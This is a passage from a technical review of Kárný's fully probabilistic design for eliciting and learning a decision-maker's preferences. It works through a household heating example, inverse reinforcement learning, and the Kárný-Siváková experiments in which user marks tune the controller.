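Kárný considers it a strength that the ideal doesn't put all its probability on the desired values, because no decision can guarantee them. That is a good reason to copy the total probability of the desired set from d̄. It isn't a reason to copy how the failures are distributed, since the householder has expressed no wish about that. The system could instead require only that I gives αᵢ the same total probability as d̄ does, and let the minimum-divergence principle handle the rest. In this example, all failures then share one multiplier, 0.75, and the probability of "off" falls to 1.5%. The modified ideal still treats cool and freezing as equally bad. To distinguish them, the householder would have to say more, and Kárný mentions that a participant could name several sets in order of decreasing desirability. (The modification is a suggestion based on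 this analysis, not part of his method.)

### Declared and hidden assumptions

Kárný states several assumptions. The desired sets stay the same from one decision to the next unless the participant announces a change. The environment model is known except for a finite number of parameters, which don't change over time. The participant faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, and each choice affects later ones only through what the system learns. The system also has a model of the unknown optimal strategy, with parameters it can learn from data.

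Kárný also states that the overall desired set contains every combination of individually desired values, so it can't represent a preference for some of those combinations over others. Suppose a diner likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish. If they list both foods and both wines as desired, the set contains all four possible meals, which amounts to no preference, and Kárný's definition excludes it. If they list only meat and red wine, the set leaves out fish with white wine, which they also like. Again, the builder would have to define a new attribute, such as whether the wine suits the food.

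The method makes three hidden assumptions: that the additive rule is right, that all the values in a desired set should be treated equally when the system picks d̄, and that what is achievable is a good guide to what is desirable. If the controller learns that the house is draughty and economy is still the reference decision, the ideal probability of comfort falls, although the householder wants a warm room as much as before. Kárný presents this link as an advantage because it keeps the ideal realistic and lets it improve as the system learns. But a reader can't tell whether a low probability in the ideal means that the householder doesn't care about warmth or that the boiler is weak.

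The assumption with the most influence on the result may be the model of the optimal strategy. Kárný says that the completion relies on s being a good guess. For the two settings in his table, the calculation can be repeated with different guesses:

| Probability of setting 2 in s | Ideal probability that both are ready | Probability of setting 2 in the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
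| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The reference decision (setting 2) and the householder's wishes are the same in every row. Yet these wishes shift the controller by at most two percentage points from the value given by s. If s starts as a poor guess, the system will follow it almost unchanged until new data correct it.

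## Can preferences be learnt from observed decisions?

Learning preferences from observed decisions takes none of the participant's time. A heating log that records every setting and its results might contain much of what the householder would otherwise have to explain. Kárný considers learning from data vital when preferences change. Kárný and Guy (2010), in *Preference Elicitation in Fully Probabilistic Design of Decision Strategies*, had already argued that fully probabilistic design makes it possible to do this systematically.

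A log records what somebody did, which may not have been best for them. Householders choose settings out of habit, and a controller that is still learning makes poor choices. If every decision had come from the best strategy, the system could learn that strategy by Bayes' rule, the same way it learns the environment model. Otherwise, it first has to work out which decisions are worth copying.

### Weighting decisions by their chance of success

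This problem arises in Kárný's method because completing the ideal distribution requires s(d), a model of the optimal strategy. The system estimates s(d) by counting, as it does for the environment model. Each decision has a count v(d), which starts from a prior guess, and s(d) is v(d) divided by the sum of the counts for all decisions.

One option is to add 1 to a decision's count only when all the attributes turn out as desired. But such results may be rare, and a bad decision sometimes succeeds by luck. Kárný therefore adds a fraction after every decision:

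v(dₜ) increases by φₜ, where φₜ = Pr(a is in α | dₜ).

Here dₜ is the decision at step t, α is the set of desired results, and the probability comes from the environment model after it has learnt from the latest result. In the general version, φₜ is an exponent in Bayes' rule. The system learns fully from the decision when φₜ is 1 and ignores the decision when φₜ is 0. Kárný derives this form from the minimum Kullback-Leibler divergence principle, but the principle doesn't determine φₜ. He calls his choice of φₜ ad hoc, though his experience with it has been positive.

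Suppose there are two decisions with starting counts of 4 and 1, so s gives decision 2 a probability of 0.20. The attributes have six possible combinations of values, one of which is desired, and the environment model starts with a count of 0.1 for each. The controller tries decision 2 and gets the desired combination, so the estimated chance of success becomes 1.1/1.6, or 0.69. Adding this estimate to decision 2's count gives 1.69 and raises its probability to 0.30. If the attempt had failed, the estimate would have been 0.1/1.6, or 0.06, and the probability would still have risen to 0.21, because using a decision always adds to its count.

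### A simulation with two decisions

Kárný tested the method with these starting counts, chosen to favour the worse decision. The first attribute has two possible values and the second has three, and the participant wants one particular value of each. When both attributes have equal weight, the system uses the averages in the last column as scores to pick its reference decision.

| Decision | Both as desired | First as desired | Second as desired | Average of first and second |
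|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

He compared three strategies over 100 steps, using the same random seed for each. The naive strategy always takes the current reference decision. The optimal strategy is given the probabilities and always takes decision 2. The proposed strategy builds an ideal distribution at each step and draws its decision from the result of fully probabilistic design.

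| Strategy | Decision 2 taken | First as desired | Second as desired | Both as desired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 55 | 37 | 20 |
| Proposed | 60 | 57 | 50 | 36 |
| Optimal | 100 | 55 | 58 | 44 |

(The last column is calculated from the estimation errors that Kárný reports. Those errors fit starting counts of 1 in the environment model, not the 0.1 he states. With counts of 1, the weight after the successful attempt above would be 0.29 instead of 0.69.)

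The proposed strategy recovered from a bad start and used decision 2 more often as the run went on. But this is a single run in which, by chance, decision 2 did better than expected. Under the true probabilities, the expected number of full successes is 20 for the naive strategy, 29 for the proposed strategy's mix of decisions, and 35 for the optimal strategy.

The runs also happened to hide a conflict between the attributes. Kárný concludes that only the second attribute is sensitive to the decision, since the first took its desired value about equally often in every run. But his own table of probabilities gives the first attribute its desired value 60% of the time under decision 1 and only 45% under decision 2. Decision 2 is better for this participant because it gains more on the second attribute than it loses on the first.

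### Trying decisions that look worse

The naive strategy took the worse decision every time because it never gathered any evidence about the other one. With equal starting counts for all six combinations, an untried decision has an estimated probability of 1/2 for the first desired value and 1/3 for the second, an average of 0.417. Decision 1 has a true average of 0.450, so once the naive strategy has settled on it, it stays there unless a run of unfavourable outcomes brings the estimate below 0.417.

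This is the conflict between *exploitation*, taking the decision that looks best now, and *exploration*, trying others to learn about them. Kárný considers the best balance mostly infeasible to calculate and only outlines an approximation. His simulation instead uses *certainty equivalence*, which treats the current estimates as if they were exact. He notes a proof that, in problems with a finite number of values, such a strategy can fail when it isn't randomised.

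He also tried a more cautious strategy that accounted for the uncertainty of the estimates but still planned only one step ahead. It explored even less than certainty equivalence and worked badly. Information has no value in a one-step plan because there is no later decision that could benefit from what the system learns.

In the simulation, the strategy explored by randomising, and chose the worse option in 40 of the 100 decisions. Kárný conjectures that this exploration fades at a suitable rate, and says that runs of 1,000 steps or more converged as expected, but gives no figures for them.

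### Where the learnt strategy ends up

The probabilities in the simulation allow two checks on that claim. (Both are calculations for this example, not results from the chapter.)

Decision 2's average score is only slightly higher than decision 1's (0.475 against 0.450). If the first attribute has weight w, decision 1 scores 0.3 + 0.3w and decision 2 scores 0.5 − 0.05w, so decision 1 scores higher when w exceeds 4/7. Even with equal weights, the system needs nearly 2,000 observations of each decision before the difference is twice its standard error. Until then, it will often pick the wrong reference decision and copy the wrong probabilities into its ideal.

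Changing the weights can also make two parts of the method conflict. At w = 0.6, the reference decision is decision 1. But φ depends only on the chance that both attributes are as desired, so it stays at 0.20 for decision 1 and 0.35 for decision 2 whatever the participant's weights. The copied probabilities then push the controller towards decision 1, while the learnt model of the optimal strategy pushes it towards decision 2.

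The other check is whether s approaches the optimal strategy, which would give decision 2 a probability of 1. If a log contains both decisions equally often, each use of decision 1 adds about 0.20 to its count and each use of decision 2 adds about 0.35, so the share of decision 2 approaches only 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. Counting only full successes leads to the same limit, because a decision that succeeds 35% of the time then adds 0.35 on average. The fractional weights make learning smoother but don't change what the system learns, which is the share of successes that came from each decision. That share also depends on how often each decision was tried. If decision 2 makes up only a tenth of the log, its share approaches 0.16, and s favours the worse decision however long the log is.

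The limit is different when the controller produces its own log. As s shifts towards decision 2, the controller takes that decision more often, which shifts s further. With the environment known and random variation ignored, the controller still takes the worse decision about 41% of the time at step 100, 17% at step 1,000 and 6% at step 10,000. Kárný's claim of convergence is therefore plausible for this environment, but convergence is slow and would not occur with somebody else's log, because it relies on the controller changing its own behaviour.

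Zugarová and Guy used logs of another agent's decisions. They weighted each past decision by the probability that the current ideal gives to the agent's action and its outcome, divided by the ideal's largest probability. Their simulated system had three states, four actions and randomly generated dynamics, and the aim was to be in state 1 as often as possible. Each log held 60 steps by an agent that had planned optimally for its own aim, and they repeated each experiment 100 times.

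When the earlier agent aimed only for state 3, the strategy learnt from its log did worse than choosing actions at random. Occasional random actions brought it slightly above that level. When the earlier agent aimed for states 1 and 2 equally, the learnt strategy nearly matched fully probabilistic design with a perfect environment model. It did better still when the earlier and current agents had the same aim. This fits the calculation above, because an agent that avoids state 1 rarely takes the actions that lead there, and weighting can't restore actions missing from the log.

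These methods also need the participant's stated wishes before they can use the log. Kárný computes his weights from the desired sets, and Zugarová and Guy compute theirs from a finished ideal, so the weights contain no new information about what the participant wants. An unstated wish can affect the result only through the frequency of decisions. If a householder avoids a setting on nine evenings out of ten because it makes the boiler noisy, the learnt strategy will avoid it too. The log would be the same if the householder avoided the setting out of habit, so it can't be used to tell a wish from a habit.

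### Working back from choices to utilities

Another line of research starts without any stated wishes and looks for a utility function that would explain the choices. An early example is Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, describe the main idea. If a rational participant chose d when d′ was available, then

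Σ M(a|d) · u(a) ≥ Σ M(a|d′) · u(a).

Each observed choice therefore rules out some utility functions, as an answer to a question would. The observer has to know the probabilities and assume the participant used the same ones.

In the original heating example, let m be the utility of the middle result, which steady heating guarantees, and let p be economy's chance of the best result, which varies with the weather. If the householder chooses steady heating when p is 0.7 and economy when p is 0.8, then m lies between 0.7 and 0.8, just as if the householder had answered two lottery questions. If economy always succeeded or always failed, the choices would show only that the middle result lies between the other two. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* makes the same point about yes-or-no decisions, such as a juror's verdicts on uncertain evidence, which reveal how the juror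 trades off convicting the innocent against letting criminals go free.

Real choices soon contradict each other. If the householder picks steady heating at p = 0.8 one week and economy at p = 0.7 the next, no single value of m fits both. *Utility Extraction* credits Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen with the first algorithms for such cases, which treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function.

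Inverse reinforcement learning infers a *reward function*, which assigns a utility to each step of a task, from an expert's behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, combines a prior over reward functions with the evidence from the expert's actions to get a distribution over reward functions. This is the same Bayesian loop as in elicitation by questions, except that the system doesn't choose what to ask.

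The response model matters just as much here. Suppose the householder chooses steady heating on eight of ten evenings when p is 0.7. Under the logit model, the best-fitting value of m is 0.77 if β is 20 and 0.84 if β is 10. The ten choices therefore fit both a reliable householder with a mild preference and an unreliable one with a stronger preference. Choices at other values of p can distinguish the two, provided the logit model is right.

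Even perfectly consistent behaviour fits many utility functions. The scale and origin are always arbitrary, and a function that gives every result the same utility makes any behaviour optimal. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason and adds a normalisation constraint to exclude trivial solutions such as the constant function. The constraint doesn't identify which of the remaining functions is the participant's own.

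### Recovering an ideal distribution

Garrabé, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control*, apply the same approach to a close relative of fully probabilistic design. They assume that the observed agent minimises the divergence from a reference distribution q plus an expected cost c. For a single decision, the agent's strategy is then

S(d) ∝ q(d) · exp[−ω(d) − (expected cost of d)],

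where ω(d) is the divergence of M(a|d) from q(a|d). Garrabé and Russo describe fully probabilistic design as the case with no separate cost. One can also multiply exp(−c) into q and rescale to get an ideal distribution, so estimating c shows how the agent's ideal differs from q.

To estimate the cost, Garrabé and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of known features and choose the weights that make the observed decisions most probable. This problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The method also avoids solving the whole planning problem again for every candidate cost, as many other methods must.

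Garrabé and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to balance upright. The agent's true cost was the squared angle from upright plus 0.01 times the squared speed of rotation. From 300 data points in one simulation, the method estimated a cost of 3.3 times the absolute angle plus 2.03 times the absolute speed. They point out that the estimate correctly gave the angle more weight than the speed. A new controller that used the estimate also kept the pendulum upright.

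But the two costs describe rather different preferences. Under the true cost, an angle of 0.1 radians is as bad as a speed of 1 radian per second. Under the estimated cost, it is only as bad as a speed of 0.16 radians per second. The estimate used absolute values as features, so no choice of weights could have reproduced the squares in the true cost. The estimate was good enough for balancing this pendulum, but it could lead to poor decisions on a task where the agent has to trade angle against speed.

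The method also needs to know q. In the boiler example, the controller started early on 61% of evenings because its ideal gave comfort a probability of 0.9 and each setting 0.5. A participant who doesn't care about comfort and only wants the boiler to start early on 61% of evenings would behave identically. If a new boiler made both settings equally likely to warm the bedroom, the first ideal would lead to early starts on 50% of evenings, while the second participant would still want 61%. An observer who doesn't know q can't predict which will happen.

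Recent work in control theory offers guarantees under strong conditions. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) proves that, with enough demonstrations and a fine enough approximation, the expert's behaviour becomes nearly optimal under the estimated cost function, though other cost functions might also explain it. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) aims to recover the parameters of the expert's actual cost function. It assumes that the expert is optimal and that the data include every state the expert has a non-negligible chance of visiting. A careful householder's log can meet the second condition without including a freezing night, so parameters estimated from other nights would have to determine the cost of a freezing one.

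### When the participant makes mistakes

According to *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011), inverse methods for a single agent assume that observed behaviour is an approximately optimal solution to an unknown decision problem. If the behaviour is not close to optimal, an agent's mistake can be indistinguishable from a preference.

Suppose two householders choose between economy and steady heating every evening, and p is again the true chance that economy leaves the bedroom comfortable. The first judges p correctly and has a utility of 0.8 for the middle result. The second has a utility of 0.6 for the same result and always underestimates p by 0.2.

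| Householder | Utility of the middle result | Chooses economy when | Better off with economy when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.8 | p is above 0.8 | p is above 0.8 |
| Pessimistic | 0.6 | p is above 0.8 | p is above 0.6 |

They choose the same setting in all weather, so a log of any length would be the same for both. A system that assumes rational choices will conclude that m is 0.8 for each of them. On an evening when p is 0.7, it will select steady heating for the pessimistic householder, who would gain 0.1 from economy. The system knows the true probability but has built the householder's error into their utility function, so its better forecast doesn't help them. (The example is an illustration. An extreme version is someone with exactly opposite preferences who always picks the worst option.)

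A response model with random errors doesn't solve this, because the pessimistic householder makes the same mistake every time. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead model systematic mistakes. Their model allows for people who have false beliefs or who fail to carry out their plans because nearby rewards tempt them, and it infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. In their experiment, human subjects who saw the same choices as the model also explained them by systematic deviations from optimal behaviour.

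This can work when a bias leaves a distinctive pattern, as when someone plans each morning to save money but spends it each evening. The two householders' decisions show no such pattern. If the system initially assigns the two equal probability, it will still do so after observing a thousand evenings. A prior that makes pessimism rare would let the system choose between them, but the conclusion about m would then come from the prior.

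Some extra information about beliefs is enough to tell the two householders apart. When p is 0.7, the system can ask on how many of ten such nights economy would be comfortable. The accurate householder will say seven and the pessimistic one five. The system can also display its forecast every evening and see whether their choices change. If the pessimistic householder trusts the forecast, they will start choosing economy whenever p is above 0.6, while the accurate householder will carry on as before.

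## How are the choices that the participant leaves open settled?

A householder who asks for a warm bedroom doesn't specify energy use, how often the room may be cold, or how often each boiler setting should run, so many ideal distributions fit the request. In 2013, Kárný filled such gaps by copying probabilities from a reference decision. Kárný and Guy (2019), in *Preference Elicitation within Framework of Fully Probabilistic Design of Decision Strategies*, proposed the more general rule of choosing, from all the ideal distributions that fit the participant's wishes, the one that the best strategy can match most closely.

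### The nearest ideal that fits

Let F be the set of ideal distributions that fit the wishes. The rule chooses

I\* = arg min over I in F of [min over S of D(MS||I)].

The inner minimisation is fully probabilistic design. Its best strategy leaves a divergence of −ln Σ I(d) · exp[−ω(d)], where ω(d) is the divergence of M(a|d) from I(a|d). The outer minimisation therefore selects the ideal that maximises this sum. It first selects the I(a|d) with the smallest ω(d) for each decision, then I(d).

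To continue the heating illustration, suppose that an early start makes the bedroom comfortable on 80% of mornings and a late start on 50%, and that the householder wants comfort on at least 60%. An early start already meets this wish, so its ideal copies the environment model and ω is zero. For a late start, the nearest ideal that meets the wish has comfort on exactly 60% of mornings, which gives an ω of 0.02. The selection rule therefore makes the early start the better setting. This corrects an earlier fault, in which treating 60% as an exact target made the late start rank slightly higher because 50% is closer to 60% than 80% is.

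The choice of I(d) needs an extra condition. The sum is linear in I(d), so it is largest when all the probability goes to the decision with the smallest ω. The controller would then never try anything else. Siváková (2020), in *Algoritmický výběr dosažitelných preferencí*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Kárný, explains how the 2019 method prevents this by limiting the sum of the squares of I(d), which forces the probabilities to spread out. Later versions use a general power p > 1 instead of the square and define ν = 1/(p − 1). The ideal decision rule and the best strategy are then

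I(d) ∝ exp[−ν · ω(d)] and S(d) ∝ exp[−(ν + 1) · ω(d)].

A larger ν concentrates the strategy on the decisions with the smallest ω, and a smaller ν leaves more room for exploration.

The derivation doesn't determine ν. Kárný and Siváková require only that the sum of I(d)ᵖ be finite, which is true of every rule over a finite list of decisions. Their formula is the best rule for one particular limit on that sum, and the limit depends on ω. The paper doesn't state this, but it follows from the formula. So somebody has to choose ν, and the participant's wishes about warmth don't help with that choice.

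### Turning a wish into a set

The selection rule can be applied only after someone has translated the householder's words into the set F. According to Siváková, the 2019 method did this with averages, for example by requiring an average bedroom temperature of 19 degrees. This works for environment models with bell-shaped errors, which Kárný and Guy used as their illustration. But with a finite list of states, F can be empty. For example, if even the warmest setting averages only 18 degrees, no mixture of settings averages 19.

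When planning covered several steps, the full minimisation was usually infeasible, so the method minimised a simpler quantity that leaves out everything after the next step. The part left out is never negative, so the formula Siváková gives for this quantity is a lower bound on the full divergence, although she presents it as an upper bound. Making it small therefore doesn't guarantee that the full divergence is small.

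She replaced the averages with the condition that, after every decision, the desired state must be at least as probable as any other. Some ideal always satisfies this condition. If the environment model already meets it, the ideal is identical to the model. Otherwise, her formula raises the probability of the desired state just enough to meet the condition and lowers all the others in proportion. With more than two states, this isn't always the nearest ideal. If a setting makes the room comfortable with probability 0.2, cool with 0.5 and cold with 0.3, her formula gives 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23, a divergence of 0.079. Changing only the first two probabilities, to 0.35 each, also meets the condition and has a smaller divergence of 0.066.

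Her condition affects behaviour only weakly. In one of her simulations, with three states and three decisions, each decision led to its own state 90% of the time and to each of the others 5% of the time. The controller knew these probabilities almost exactly, so it had little to learn by trying different decisions. Her formulas imply that it nevertheless took the right decision on only 56% of steps and reached the desired state on 53%, whereas always taking the right decision would have reached it on 90%. The 53% figure fits her report that the desired state occurred more than twice as often as either of the others.

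### Two wishes and a score

Kárný and Siváková translate wishes differently. The participant names a set of desired states and a set of desired decisions, such as a comfortable bedroom and a late start, because the boiler is noisy. The two wishes may conflict. A weight w between 0 and 1 balances them in a score for each decision:

ρ(d) = (1 − w) · Pr(next state is desired | d) + w · (1 if d is desired, 0 if not).

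At w = 0, only the states matter, and the desired decisions matter more as w approaches 1. Every decision must have a positive score. *Model-based preference quantification* (Kárný and Siváková, 2023) presents the selection rule as a counterpart for preferences of the minimum Kullback-Leibler divergence principle, and extends it to exploration and to balancing such contradictory wishes.

The method looks for an ideal whose decision rule gives the largest average score, subject to the spreading that ν controls. In this ideal, ω(d) equals a constant plus ln[ρ_max/ρ(d)], where ρ_max is the highest score of any decision. Substituting this into the formula for the strategy gives

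S(d) ∝ ρ(d)^(ν+1).

The papers don't write the strategy in this short form, but it follows directly from their formulas. For the householder with the noisy boiler, it leads to the following shares of early starts:

| Weight w on the late start | ν = 0.1 | ν = 1 | ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 72% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 53% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 43% | 29% |

The two settings have equal scores at a weight of 3/13, or about 0.23. The controller prefers the early start below that weight and the late start above it. Siváková and Kárný say that every decision becomes almost equally likely as ν approaches 0. This is true of the ideal decision rule, but the strategy then chooses decisions in proportion to their scores, so the top row doesn't fall to 50%.

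In the three-state example, the scores at w = 0 are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With ν = 1, the controller would make the right decision more than 99% of the time, compared with 56% under the thesis's formulas.

The short form also shows a limitation: the strategy depends only on the chance that the very next state is desired. The algorithm plans backwards over multiple steps, as fully probabilistic design normally does, but the results enter only the constant in ω(d), which is the same for every decision in a given state and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. If an early start tonight would also keep the walls warm for tomorrow, the score does not include that benefit. This is a particular problem when a desired state takes several steps to reach, because at a distance every decision has almost the same small chance of reaching it next.

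The ideal distribution itself becomes hard to interpret. Its probabilities for the next state s′ are

I(s′|d) ∝ M(s′|d) · exp[−e(d) · M(s′|d)],

where the system adjusts the number e(d) until the divergence equals the required ω(d). The desired set doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a late start makes the bedroom comfortable on 60% of mornings instead of 50%, and w is 0. The equation for e(d) then has two solutions. In one, the ideal probability of comfort after a late start is 89%, and in the other it is 24%. Both lead to the same strategy, with 64% early starts, because the strategy depends only on the size of the divergence. A householder who asked for a warm room and was shown the second ideal would think that the system had misunderstood. (The example is an analysis of the published formula for a single evening.)

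### Whether the rule adds wishes of its own

Kárný and Siváková say that the selection rule "obviously" adds no wishes or constraints to the participant's own. Elsewhere in the paper they say, more cautiously, that it should add as few as possible.

The strong claim holds in one important case, where the householder wants comfort and doesn't mention energy use. The best ideal then copies the environment model's probabilities for energy use at each level of comfort. Energy use therefore adds nothing to the divergence, and the controller favours neither saving energy nor wasting it. An ideal completed from a rough guess could favour high energy use that the householder never asked for.

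But this assumes that participants don't care about anything they don't mention. In the original heating example, a householder who asks only for comfort gets steady heating every night, with its high energy use, whether they don't care about the bill or forgot to mention it. A system can hardly avoid having some default like this, but it could ask about the bill before using it.

The strong claim fails once the translation into F is included. The thesis and the later papers use the same selection rule. With the same wish, environment and ν, the controller makes the right decision 56% of the time under one translation and more than 99% under the other. The participant chose neither translation, so the difference must come from the builder's choice.

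The rule also works poorly if it has to settle a real conflict between wishes. Suppose the householder can't say how much a quiet evening matters compared with a warm bedroom, and the system uses the rule to choose w as well. The smallest achievable divergence is 0.16 at w = 0 and ν = 1, but zero at w = 3/13. The rule would therefore select w = 3/13, where the two settings score equally, and the controller would choose between them at random. This ideal is easy to reach because it favours neither setting. Kárný and Siváková instead treat w as a separate input and get it from the participant. This is sensible, but it means that the rule doesn't settle the most important trade-off.

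### Wanting what one can get

Choosing the ideal that is easiest to approach makes the description of preferences depend on beliefs about the environment, whereas Savage kept the two separate. A householder might want one room warm on 90% of mornings without having decided whether it should be the bedroom or the study. One setting warms the bedroom on 80% of mornings, and another warms the study on 50%. The divergences are 0.04 and 0.51, so the rule adopts the bedroom as the aim. After a repair, the figures are 75% for the bedroom and 85% for the study, and the aim switches to the study although the householder's wishes haven't changed. If they work from home and would have chosen the study after some thought, the first aim was wrong, even though its small divergence made it look like a success.

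The philosopher Jon Elster discussed the human version of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called preferences that adjust to what is available *adaptive preferences*. They weaken the usual reason for satisfying preferences, since someone may be content with very little only because they have never had a chance of more. A controller that selects its aims by how easily it can reach them could likewise settle for little on the householder's behalf, without the householder noticing.

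The Prague group replies that an unreachable aim gives no guidance. Siváková points out in her thesis that no real behaviour can come close to an ideal that demands the desired state with certainty, because the divergence is infinite. Kárný and Siváková consider it a strength that their ideals are ambitious but potentially reachable.

This reply is convincing only for ideals that contain zeros. No setting can make the bedroom comfortable on 99% of mornings, but an ideal of 99% still ranks the early start well above the late one. Utilities also work when the best result is unreachable. Someone who would love 22 degrees but can only have 17 or 14 still has a clear reason to choose 17. A slightly unrealistic ideal is enough to avoid infinite divergences, so it doesn't have to be limited to what the boiler can achieve.

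In the two-wish method, the objection applies to the ideal distribution but not to the strategy. The score ρ(d) is the expected value of a fixed utility function, which gives 1 − w for a desired state and w for a desired decision. This function contains no beliefs about the boiler, so when the boiler changes, the scores change because the forecast does, as Savage would want. Siváková and Kárný remark that ρ plays the role of a reward. A builder worried about adaptive preferences can therefore store the desired sets and w as the householder's preferences, and treat the ideal as an intermediate result of the calculation. But the utility function is again additive, so it can't represent a householder who minds the noise of an early start only when the bedroom turns out cold anyway.

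### A second controller that learns from marks

The participant still has to supply w and ν. Siváková and Kárný think that people can't say how much they prefer one wish to the other until they have watched the system at work. Two users with the same desired sets may react differently to the same behaviour, because the right values depend on each user's state of mind. They think query-based elicitation, which asks a series of chosen questions, would be cumbersome for a system that acts continuously.

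A second controller, which runs more slowly than the first, tunes both parameters, w and ν, from the user's school marks. After every ten steps, the user sees the latest states and decisions and may give a mark. The second controller then picks one of the nine possible changes to the parameters.

The second controller uses the same algorithm as the first. In the 2021 version, its state was the user's mark and its desired state was a mark of 1. In the version published after the 2022 workshop in Udine, the state records only whether the latest mark was better than, equal to or worse than the previous one, and the desired state is "better". This reduces the number of situations from 45 to 27. Runs of 800 steps also allow up to 80 marks, so the system has about three marks per situation instead of one.

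The new target has a drawback. A user who gives the best mark every time never produces an improvement, so by this standard the second controller fails with a perfectly satisfied user. A user whose marks alternate between 1 and 2 satisfies it half the time. Nothing in the target tells the controller to leave good settings alone. (This is an analysis of the published target. The paper doesn't discuss it.)

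### What happened in the heating simulation

Siváková and Kárný tested the method on a simulated heating system with 15 states and seven decisions. They built its probability table by running a heating equation with random decisions. The equation must be misprinted, because the values it gives as printed would swing between positive and negative and grow by about half at every step. A version with the time lags shifted by one would be stable. The results come from the finished table, so the misprint doesn't affect the comparison between runs, but it makes the experiment hard to repeat.

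In the main test, Siváková and Kárný instructed the users to want state 8 and decision 4, so the marks reflect an assigned wish. To compare the runs, the experimenters gave each decision a penalty between 0 and 3 and each state a penalty between 0 and 4, depending on how far it was from the desired one.

| Run of 800 steps | Price of decisions | Price of states | Total | Decision 4 taken | State 8 reached |
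|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed w = 0, ν = 1 | 1086 | 370 | 1456 | 170 | 440 |
| Fixed w = 0.3, ν = 1 | 181 | 475 | 656 | 698 | 335 |
| First user's marks | 281 | 403 | 684 | 614 | 403 |
| Second user's marks | 219 | 420 | 639 | 692 | 386 |

The comparison with the total of 1456 is unfair and makes the marks look very effective. The talk slides *User's Feedback in Preference Elicitation* (Siváková, 2022) show that the controller in the first run was given no preference about decisions, yet the total penalises it for departing from decision 4. Its state penalty of 370 is still a rough guide to what the method can achieve when it pursues only state 8.

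The fair comparison is with the run that used a fixed weight of 0.3. Relative to that run, the first user's total cost was 4% higher and the second's was 3% lower, so their average was slightly worse. With two users and a single random seed, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Siváková and Kárný call the second user's run the best result of their experiments. It did have the lowest total cost, but that isn't evidence that marks work better than a reasonable guess.

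The totals also depend on a weighting that nobody elicited, because adding the two figures treats one unit of departure in the state as exactly as bad as one unit in the decision. Both users' runs had smaller departures in the state and larger ones in the decision than the fixed run. If departures in the state counted double, both users would have lower totals than the fixed weight, 1087 and 1059 against 1131. The fixed weight would have the lowest total if departures in the decision counted double, with 837 against 965 and 858. Siváková and Kárný accept that users differ in what they are willing to give up, and they consider the numerical comparison secondary to the users getting what they wanted. To test whether users did, they could show them recordings of several runs without saying which one used their marks, and ask which they prefer.

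The earlier experiments by Kárný and Siváková gave less favourable results. The runs lasted 500 steps, and the users wanted state 7 and decision 4. The paper reports only the loss for decisions, which was 134 with a fixed weight of 0.3, 350 with the first user's marks and 610 with the second's. A controller given no preference about decisions had a loss of 576, lower than the second user's. The users may have accepted worse decisions in return for better states, but this can't be checked without the losses for states. Kárný and Siváková concede that an expert could find a reasonable fixed compromise, though it would take some effort.

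A fixed weight of 10 reduced the price of decisions to zero. In the 2021 paper, w can be any non-negative number because the probability of a desired state isn't multiplied by 1 − w, so a weight of 10 there corresponds to 0.91 on the later scale. Kárný and Siváková warn that the controller explores dangerously little at any weight of 1 or more. This is because the desired decision then scores at least 1 even if it never leads to the desired state, and no other decision can score more than 1.

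### The strict marker

In another test from the later paper, the users wanted state 6, which was hard to reach, and had no preference about decisions. With ν fixed at 1, the controller rarely reached state 6. After trying many values, Siváková and Kárný got much better results with ν fixed at 5. The first user's marks kept ν between 2 and 5 most of the time, and state 6 became the most frequent state. The second user marked strictly, so ν fell to 0.1 and the results got worse. Siváková and Kárný call this outcome a dead end.

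They explain that bad marks made the algorithm explore more, in search of something the user would like, and so visit state 6 less often. The effect can be large. Suppose one decision reaches the desired state 30% of the time and each of the other six reaches it 10% of the time. With w = 0, the strategy takes the best decision 99% of the time at ν = 5, 60% at ν = 1 and 36% at ν = 0.1. The share of steps that end in the desired state falls from 30% to 22% and then to 17%, which gives a strict user a reason to give more bad marks.

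Two features of the design may have made recovery harder, though this is conjecture based on the published algorithm. If a user always gives a 5, the marks don't change, so the second controller can't learn which direction is better. The two controllers also share the same ν, which the second controller should correct. When ν falls, the second controller becomes less selective about its own changes, which makes that correction harder. If one change to the parameters has a 50% chance of improving the mark and each of the other eight has a 10% chance, the second controller picks the good one 76% of the time at ν = 1 and only 42% at ν = 0.1.

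Some people use the scale more strictly than others, and a system could avoid this problem by asking which of two periods was better. Strict and lenient users who agree about the behaviour would then give the same answer. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons for *model predictive control*, a method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step of the plan. It constructs the objective function that the controller optimises from people's preferences, which is more ambitious than adjusting two parameters of an objective whose form is already fixed. However, users have to remember or review both periods to compare them, whereas they can give a mark by considering only the latest one.

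Siváková later developed a Python app to survey how differently people mark similar sequences of states and decisions, and whether they are satisfied with the results. Two users are far too few to show whether strict marking is rare or common.

### Settings that tune settings

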